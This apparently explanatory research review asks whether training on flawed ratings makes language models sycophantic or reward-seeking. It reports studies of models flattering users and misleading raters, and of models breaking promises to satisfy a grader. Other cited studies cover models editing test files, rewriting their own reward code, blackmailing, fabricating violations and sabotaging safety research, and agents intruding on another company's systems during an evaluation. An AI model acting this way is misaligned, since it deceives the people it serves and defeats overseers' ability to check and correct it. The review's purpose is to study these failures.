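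The case for early lessons and the case for simplicity depend on different views of training. Hubinger contrasts *high path dependence*, in which the finished model depends on the route training took, with *low path dependence*, in which similar runs end at the same simple solution. He finds evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT given the same further training sometimes generalised quite differently, but networks learning arithmetic sometimes go a long time without finding the general method and then converge on exactly the right algorithm, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. If he is right, early honesty offers little protection, and the outcome depends more on whether the exceptions or the general rule is simpler.

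### Do strong models copy the errors of weak teachers?

Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalisation* give some evidence on whether a capable model can learn the intended task from flawed feedback. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels produced by much weaker ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The strong models consistently outperformed the weak ones, which they could not have done by copying every error.

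In the best-known case, the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2 and the student was GPT-4. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers, the student came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which of the tasks tested is the closest to what a reward model does. On that task, training without the added term usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

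Burns and colleagues warned that human errors might be easier to copy than a small model's. A student model may fail to reproduce a small model's mistakes partly because they are hard to predict. A model trained on human writing should be much better at predicting what people get wrong.

In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified kind of weak-to-strong training, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it fails to fit the teacher's labels. In their setting, the student improves because its existing concepts can express the truth better than they can express the teacher's errors. A language model with an accurate concept of its raters might lack that protection, since it could express their errors as easily as the truth.

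### Generalising far enough, but not too far

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre notices that his hope for a safe outcome requires a model to generalise, but only up to a point. Suppose raters mark down plans that involve stabbing, shooting or freezing people. The model should learn that violating people's bodies is bad. A model that generalises less than that is dangerous, because it might learn only not to stab anyone with a pine-handled knife, and treat a birch-handled one as a clever alternative.

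If the model generalises further, it might learn that a single process produced all the ratings, and aim to satisfy that process. Each new rating would then only teach it more about what raters approve of, and it would avoid violence only where it predicted they would object. Tyre worries that a good enough learner would come to seek approval in this way, because that aim fits all the ratings, including the mistaken ones that don't fit an aim of avoiding violence.

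Tyre's argument resembles the description-length comparison, except that it leaves out the preference for simpler or more familiar rules. Given unlimited data, a model without that preference would end up with whichever rule predicts the ratings best. But a long enough list of exceptions can also predict every rating the model was trained on.

Wentworth answers by distinguishing hard-coded urges, which produce useful behaviour directly, from general reasoning, which uses a model of the world to search for plans that achieve some aim. He claims, with many caveats, that an AI system is general only to the extent that it relies on such reasoning. He thinks people rely heavily on urges because evolution made them barely general enough to take over the world. Developers would probably keep training an AI system after it passed that point, so he expects urges to play a smaller part in its motivation.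 The comparison with people would hold better if a system passed that point only after training, for instance because someone found better prompts for it.

Tyre was not sure whether a model would learn a general goal or a set of exceptions. GPT-4 seemed fairly general to him, but he guessed that it was closer to a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. He thought such rules might last because a person who constantly calculates their own advantage has to think a lot, and their friends may notice, so caring about those friends can work about as well. He expected this to matter less for systems with far more computing capacity than a brain.

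Models that reason at length before they answer fit Wentworth's description better than GPT-4 did. But his distinction concerns how broadly a model will pursue an aim, not which aim it has. An honest model could use the same general reasoning to find out what is true about an unfamiliar subject. To show that a model would use this reasoning to seek approval instead, Wentworth still needs his earlier claim that training favours the pursuit of ratings.

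### Would approval replace the other motives or join them?

Training might also leave a model with several motives at once. The commenter Not Relevant, who had debated with Cotra how often raters make errors, also asked whether training would turn a model's whole objective into the pursuit of reward or only add that pursuit to its other habits.

The commenter Not Relevant saw evidence on each side. Some research suggested that once a network is accurate enough, it may not move to a better hypothesis, even a simpler one. If so, a model whose habits already score well might never replace them. Grokking suggests that networks do sometimes switch late in training, but Not Relevant understood it to occur mostly when training also shrinks the weights, which adds pressure towards simpler solutions.

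Suppose a model gives truth a weight of 0.7 and approval a weight of 0.3. Repeating the Great Wall myth would lose one unit of truth and gain one of approval, for a weighted total of −0.4, so the model would correct the user. Softening its criticism of a poem might lose only 0.1 units of truth and gain 0.5 of approval, for a total of +0.08, so the model would soften it. This model would flatter people only about small things. If raters kept rewarding the myth, training could keep raising the weight on approval, or it could teach the model an exception for landmarks and leave both weights unchanged.

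In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* as a way to reason about such mixtures. It treats a trained AI system as a set of cognitive patterns that compete for influence over its behaviour. To predict which patterns will drive the system after deployment, one asks which cause actions that make training keep and strengthen those patterns.

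A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that selection would favor. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake. *Schemers* seek the same influence as a means to long-term power. *Kludges* pursue a collection of narrower goals that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering users or hard-coding the expected test answers.

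A model that learns a general rule of seeking raters' approval is a fitness-seeker, meaning that it pursues whatever training reinforces. A model that learns the intended values plus a set of exceptions looks much like a kludge, a patchwork of motivations that together score well in training. If raters make predictable mistakes, a model with only the intended values won't earn the most reward possible, but those values could still survive a real training run in which exploiting the mistakes gained little.

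The best-performing versions of all three kinds of pattern behave the same way in training, so selecting on behaviour can't determine which one a model learns. The follow-up post argues that the difference matters a great deal later, because a more capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to obtain reward, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks would be unlikely to pursue new strategies competently.

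*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* starts with a hypothetical AI system that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its AI safety work sloppy. The paper calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation" and proposes satisfying the drive so that the system can concentrate on helping. The proposal makes sense only if approval or reward is one of several things the system wants, because a system that wanted only a high score would have no reason to help once it had one.

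The behavioral selection model doesn't account for an AI reflecting on its own motives, which might be the dominant influence on those motives, according to the follow-up post. An AI with honest values and seventeen exceptions might notice that the exceptions conflict with its other values, and drop them. It might also notice that all seventeen exceptions win the rater's approval, and start seeking approval more generally.

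## Does flawed feedback make trained models tell people what pleases them?

Whether a model learns a general rule of seeking approval or a list of exceptions, training on raters' mistakes should make it tell people what pleases them more often. For this to happen, raters must sometimes prefer a pleasing false answer, the reward model must learn that preference, and optimisation against the reward model must make pleasing answers more common. There is fairly good evidence that raters and reward models tend to favour answers that agree with the user, but the evidence on optimisation is mixed.

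### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the first systematic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in 2023. They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The chatbots gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. The chatbots often backed down when a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, a chatbot's accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the chatbots often accepted the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

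Developers had trained all five on human feedback, but that doesn't show the feedback was responsible. So the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

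Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, though not always the very best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 percent to 56 percent at most. In the usual reward-model formula, that is a lead of about 0.24 points. The lead is small, but it is available whenever a user reveals an opinion, which fits Cotra's picture of slight, continual pressure better than the picture of rare accidents. (Not all of it is error, since users are often right.)

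Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing convincing answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. People and reward models tended to choose the correction, but they chose the sycophantic answer "a non-negligible fraction of the time". As the earlier calculation about popular myths showed, a model gains by repeating a false belief only where raters are fooled by it more than half the time. Raters could therefore prefer the truth in general and still reward flattery more than correction on some misconceptions.

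### What optimisation does with the preference

The same researchers then optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using both reinforcement learning and *best-of-N sampling*, which generates N answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. As they optimised harder, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because sycophancy is only one of many qualities that the reward model rewards.

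They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding a user request for the most truthful answer to each conversation before scoring it. Best-of-N sampling produced more truthful answers with this version than with the ordinary one. The reward model could apparently already distinguish truthful answers, but scored them too low without the request.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains why optimisation can push either way. Take a question on which the user is wrong, and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. If training reaches its ideal end point, then

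(odds of agreeing after training) / (odds before) = M(agree) / M(correct)

where M is the average of e^(βr) over the answers of each kind, r is an answer's score, and β measures how hard training pushes. (A weaker penalty for departing from the starting model means a larger β.) Sycophancy on that question increases exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct).

When β is small, training favors whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. When β is large, the best-scoring answers of each kind matter most, and the result can reverse. Suppose the starting model agrees with the Great Wall myth 10 percent of the time. Every correction scores 1 point. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 4. Agreeing answers therefore average only 0.4 points, and at β = 0.1 training reduces agreement slightly, to 9.5 percent. But agreement rises to 21 percent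 at β = 1 and 82 percent at β = 2, so a developer who extrapolated from light training would be wrong about heavy training.

The analysis also links the reward model's scores to the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups' average scores. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average when the average log-odds that raters prefer them in these comparisons is above zero.

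This is a stricter condition than winning most comparisons. For example, raters might compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. They prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60 percent of the time, but the tenth is absurd and wins only 1 percent of the time. The agreeing answers win 54 percent of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the correction scores higher than their average.

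To see how often the condition holds, the researchers added a mistaken suggestion or objection from the user to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Over the whole set, the model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

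So these reward models favoured correction on most questions, even though every question contained a mistake the model could endorse. The figure may not carry over to ordinary training, because the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, and answers given without those instructions might score differently. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Even so, it helps explain the earlier mixed result, because a reward model can increase sycophancy on some questions while reducing it on others.

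### When training makes raters worse

So far the raters' weaknesses have stayed the same while the model changed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training also makes raters err more often. They used two seven-billion-parameter models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. They trained one version of this model with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

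The other model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

Forty-five people then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

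| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before | After | Wrong answers that raters approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, raters did worse after training than they would have by tossing a coin. Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the task, made more errors after training, so a few gullible people do not explain the decline. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since raters used the full three minutes on questions both times and wrote slightly more tests for the programs produced after training.

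After training, the models' work was harder to judge. The first model already invented evidence before training, but afterward its inventions sounded more plausible and it stopped contradicting itself within an argument. The second model wrote more tangled programs, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

This can happen without any intent to mislead. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers come with flimsy arguments, which raters approve 10 percent of the time, and half with polished ones, which they approve 70 percent of the time. Raters then approve 40 percent of the wrong answers. If training raises the share with polished arguments to 90 percent, raters approve 64 percent. The raters are as perceptive as before, but training has removed most of the errors they would have caught. Tyre described this mechanism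 in his dialogue with Wentworth. It also works without human raters, since two automatic tests supplied the reward for the programs.

The earlier calculation of how many errors it takes to reinforce approval-seeking used a fixed error rate. These results suggest that the rate can rise during training, so a developer who measured raters' reliability on a model's early answers could badly underestimate how often they would misjudge its later ones.

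When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at their tasks and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. But the size of the effect probably depends on the conditions. Both models were small, the time limits were tight, and Wen and colleagues did not test raters of different ability. The two-test rule was also a crude substitute for a human rater, although it matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched one another's.

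### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thought had gone wrong with the update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In some cases, the model's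 memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in a first statement that it focused too much on short-term feedback. That statement is quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

OpenAI therefore partly blamed the thumbs data, in what it called an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can check how much that reward contributed.

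A modest change in the mix of rewards can reverse which behaviour training favours, even if the individual signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above agreement, and users' clicks score agreement two points above a correction. Training then favours correction if clicks make up less than a third of the total reward, and agreement if they make up more.

Clicks also differ from paid ratings because the person judging the answer is the one who asked the question. A user who believes the Great Wall myth may well click thumbs-down on a correction, whereas a paid rater might know the correction is right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* includes the conjecture that ratings from users produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters do. The GPT-4o episode fits that conjecture but doesn't test it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already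 seen models trained on feedback from simulated users learn to manipulate those users.

The users' preference for agreement also helped to hide the fault, because feedback that rewards flattery during training can't be relied on to detect it afterwards. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Most of OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well.

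### How much sycophancy was there before the ratings?

Two studies from 2026 measured how sycophantic models were before anyone rated their answers, which none of the evidence so far shows. They used open models whose developers had released copies from several stages of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then teaches it to imitate example answers, and *preference training* teaches it from comparisons between answers.

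In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small models at each stage. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued with it, sided with the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy, and 50 percent is neutral on the opinion test.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
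|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
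| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3 had the largest late increase, becoming 11.7 points more likely to side with users' opinions. That increase came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

These results count against the view that raters' preferences are the main source of sycophancy, but those preferences may still contribute. In all three families, the answers that won comparisons scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than those that lost. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from leading commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so the small models could have picked up raters' preferences by imitation. Yang and colleagues could not measure this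 influence.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed because they measured two different behaviours. One is deference to a claim that appears alongside the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model they tested already deferred in this way, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training made models more confident in their answers and changed how much weight they gave each source, but mostly didn't change how they ranked the sources.

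The other behaviour is giving up an answer after the user objects. Base models seldom did this when the user asked whether they were sure without offering an alternative. Every model given further training gave up its answers more often than its base model did. In the Tülu 3 family, the behaviour was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every stage.

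These recent measurements don't show whether sycophancy in the leading chatbots has grown or shrunk since 2023, because they come mostly from models with eight billion parameters or fewer and use different tests from those Sharma and colleagues gave to commercial chatbots. The final versions of the small models still side with the user's opinion more than 90 percent of the time.

A falling score on the same test would be hard to interpret too. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs its own answer's lead. If an older model's answer leads by one point and a user's claim takes away two, the model switches. If a newer model's answer leads by five and the claim takes away three, the model keeps its answer, even though the claim had more influence. The newer model would look less sycophantic only because its answer had a larger lead, and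 it would also be harder to correct when it was wrong.

These scores also don't show what a model is aiming at. Adding the sentence "One of the listed options is B" made models more likely to answer B, although the sentence expresses no opinion. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Some of what looks like deference may therefore be a habit of repeating whatever the prompt contains. Backing down when a user objects looks more like approval-seeking, but the fine-tuned Tülu 3 model did this before any grader had scored its answers, and could have learned it from examples in which an assistant apologises. To distinguish a habit of agreeing from an aim of winning approval, researchers need cases in which agreeing with the user and satisfying the grader require different answers.

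## Do models trained on flawed rewards pursue the grader's judgment elsewhere?

One way to create such cases is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, applies this method to several models. The results suggest that heavy training on automatically graded tasks can make a model favour what its grader rewards over what the people it works for want. The experiments do not test whether occasional mistakes by human raters would have the same effect.

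The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. They use "grader" more broadly than the definition given earlier, for anything from a reward model in training to a check in an evaluation or a monitor after release. A model that gets high reward without representing any grader does not count as reward-seeking.

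### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The obvious test is to tell a model in its prompt what the grader rewards, but capable models can recognise that they are being tested. In one trial, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

The researchers used *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model to predict thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbook pages that all take some claim for granted. Afterwards, the model tends to act as if the claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how an AI model responded, so the trained model could not simply copy the response from them.

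In Python code, single and double quotation marks around text mean the same thing. If a model starts using double marks after reading that its grader prefers them, it may be pursuing the grader's judgment, or it may be trying to help users, assuming they like double marks too. Early trials ran into this problem when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional EU regulation on coding style, concluded that the leadership must support it, and followed it.

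The researchers therefore gave two copies of each model opposite documents. One copy read that the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, and the other read the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used double marks:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when users prefer them)

The logit of a rate is the logarithm of its odds. A change from 50 to 73 percent adds one unit to the gap, and so does a change from 95 to 98 percent, so common and rare habits can be compared. A positive gap means the grader influences the model more than users do. A gap of zero could mean that both have equal influence or that neither has any.

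Besides setting the grader against users, the researchers set it against OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which they expected to matter little to a model writing code. They also tested two other style choices, including whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a single expression.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python exercises, the gaps correctly showed whom each copy had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model had favoured the grader more strongly. The method may therefore be better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing whom it ultimately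 tries to please.

### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers gave each checkpoint the opposing documents and then tested it on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever rival the researchers compared it with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to all documents. This is some evidence that the models learned a general rule of following the grader's preferences rather than a list of exceptions for particular flaws, because such a list would not cover a preference about quotation marks that the model had only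 just read about.

The growth was clear on the short exercises, but the gap between grader and users probably shrank on a set that combined coding with moral dilemmas. Ten of the 14 sets involved situations such as a chance to falsify a compliance report. On those ten, the researchers put the probability of growth above 95 percent in 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader.

They also tested honesty with a coding task that required a particular editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

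| | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| A model that is always honest | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| A model that follows the leadership | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |
| A model that follows the grader | Breaks it | Keeps the promise |
| Early o3 checkpoint | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
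| Late o3 checkpoint | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

The late checkpoint closely fits the pattern of a model that follows the grader. The gap grew from about 0.7 log-odds at the early checkpoint to about 4.2 at the late one. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, then made the promise and broke it.

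The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading about a grader that wants tasks completed, so those documents did not teach it to break them. The opposite documents had a large effect. After reading them, it kept its word nine times in ten, even though they also said the leadership wanted the task finished. The model could evidently behave honestly, and did so when it believed honesty would score well. In a second test, the model would face bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, and the documents again made a large difference to the late checkpoint and a small one to the early checkpoint.

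These results point to reward-seeking in the narrow sense more than to approval-seeking. The documents described an automated code grader, while the rivals included users and the company's leadership. A model that mainly wanted people's approval should have sided with the people. The researchers did not include human raters as an authority, so a model trained mostly on ratings might respond to raters as strongly as o3 did to its grader. The method also doesn't show why a model follows its grader, since Cotra's Sycophant, which wants praise, and her Schemer, which behaves well to gain power, would both produce a large gap.

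### Could something else explain the rise?

A later checkpoint might follow the grader more only because it recalls the documents more often. In the longest fifth of reasoning transcripts from the ten sets of tasks with ethical conflicts, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1 percent at the early checkpoint to 11 percent at the late one. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had recalled the claims correctly. The average gap still grew, but very few of the early checkpoint's answers remained, at most 1.1 percent on any of the ten sets.

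The trend also held when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length, included garbled answers, or used plain percentages instead of log-odds. Another possibility is that later checkpoints find it less credible that a company's leadership cares about quotation marks. When asked to rate how realistic the documents seemed, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings, but the drop was about the same for all the authorities. The researchers had not yet set the grader against Python's official style guide, which would test whether a model that is better at programming just gives more weight to anything that sounds like software engineering.

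Each reported rate comes from one round of document training. The researchers repeated one case five times on a smaller model, and the rates stayed within six percentage points of each other, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. They could not repeat the o3 run, so all the evidence about growth during training comes from a single run of one model family.

Jose and Stastny (2026) raise a further doubt about the documents in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But this new belief did not prevent misalignment when they trained the model on tasks where it learned to cheat. It became more misaligned than a model that had read no such documents.

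Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour with no further training after the documents, so this failure does not carry over directly. Jose and Stastny also found that documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. When they linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, which the model did not already connect, later training did bring out that preference. A false claim about a grader's taste in quotation marks probably needs only a new association. Shallow beliefs would also tend to shrink a gap, so they are a poor explanation for one that grows. They are a bigger problem when the method finds nothing, because, as Højmark and colleagues concede, a null result on an unfamiliar model might only mean that the documents had not worked.

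Even if the rise is genuine, mistakes by o3's graders may not have caused it. Højmark and colleagues expect training to encourage attention to the grader because predicting the grader's judgment earns a high score under almost any reward, including an accurate one. A model might therefore come to follow its grader even if the grader never made a mistake. The study does not compare runs with accurate and flawed graders, so it cannot separate the effect of errors from the effect of training hard on any score.

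### Models that have learned to cheat

Comparing honest and cheating models comes closer to testing the effect of flawed rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks that required only passing a set of tests. Both learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models.

On short exercises that tested a preference about how to build lists, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and neither way of building a list is cheating. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, as well as specific ways to cheat.

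The other model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less. Its average shift rose from 2 points to 15, and when the grader disagreed with users, from 0 to only 7. On the task that involved a promise, its preference for the grader was weak or reversed. The documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be of little relevance to a model from another company, and Kimi rarely mentioned them in its reasoning on the promise task. Redwood also thought that gpt-oss-120b had learned to reward hack more readily. The same kind of training can apparently produce a strong general tendency in one model and only a weak one in another.

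The researchers compared each cheating model with the model it started from, not with a copy given the same amount of training on tests that nobody could cheat. Some of the rise from 33 to 86 points might therefore have come from the extra training on graded code and would have occurred even with sound tests. Jose and Stastny did train copies on a repaired version of their tasks, but they measured how misaligned those copies were, not how closely the copies followed the grader.

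### A model that had read about the biases first

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) gave a clearer demonstration of a general rule. To test whether investigators could discover a model's concealed aim, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first created a model with one. They trained it on synthetic documents describing dozens of supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the biases but not others.

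The model also exploited biases that it was never rewarded for exploiting in training. Learning a list of exceptions could explain why it put chocolate in recipes, but not why it acted on unrelated biases it had only read about. It had apparently connected all of these biases as things that reward models score highly.

But the researchers had told the model about the biases first. The documents listed what to exploit and gave the idea that connected the items, so the model only had to learn to act on them. A chatbot rewarded for repeating the Great Wall myth gets no such list, so it would have to work out for itself, or infer from what it had read about people, that the same raters also believe in a non-existent tax deduction.

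Pretraining already teaches a model a good deal about what people like to hear, so the set-up is less artificial than it may seem. The experiment shows that a model can use this knowledge across many topics once training rewards it for using part of it. But the researchers deliberately trained the model to exploit biases, so the experiment doesn't show that a few accidental rewards would be enough to cause this behavior.

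### When cheating leads to something worse

Other experiments have looked for wider misbehaviour after reward hacking. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, trained models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist so that an unfinished task looked complete. The models then had access to the code that calculated their own reward, and a few times they rewrote it, although nobody had trained them to do that. This happened in well under 1 percent of trials, after training that had rewarded a whole sequence of exploits, so the result is better evidence that models can do this than that they tend to.

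In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found much stronger effects. They told models about possible hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, and trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments that they knew could be hacked. Models that learned the hacks went on to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research.

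Jose and Stastny reproduced the central finding outside Anthropic. They gave 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests to Llama-3.3-70B and hinted at ways to get round the tests, such as making the program exit before any of them ran. They then gave the model opportunities for serious misconduct. In one scenario, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it worked for a trading firm that would expand the AI's role if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could fabricate the violation.

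Misaligned behaviour rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to hack. This suggests that the hacking mattered, not just the additional training. Not all of the model's other attitudes changed. For example, learning to hack had no meaningful effect on how often the original model judged ethical questions by consequences.

Blackmail and framing a colleague do not obviously please any grader, although these findings are often cited as evidence that flawed rewards produce models that pursue reward. A model that sought approval above all would have reason to avoid both if it expected to be checked. The findings fit Anthropic's persona selection model at least as well. A model that is repeatedly rewarded for what it recognises as cheating may come to simulate the kind of character who cheats, and such characters in its pretraining text also lie and sabotage. Consistent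 with this, the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompt described the hacks as acceptable, although the model kept hacking.

So a cheating model could follow its grader more closely, as gpt-oss-120b did, or it could generalise to misconduct that no grader wants. The two might occur together, but only the first supports the claim that rater errors teach approval-seeking.

### Do models already think about their graders?

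A wrong reward can strengthen approval-seeking only if the model represents its grader's opinion while answering. Some recent models do represent their graders during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

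In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but an attached note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint chose to satisfy the grader. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in about 30 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in about 40 percent.

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. This does not establish what in their training caused that aim.

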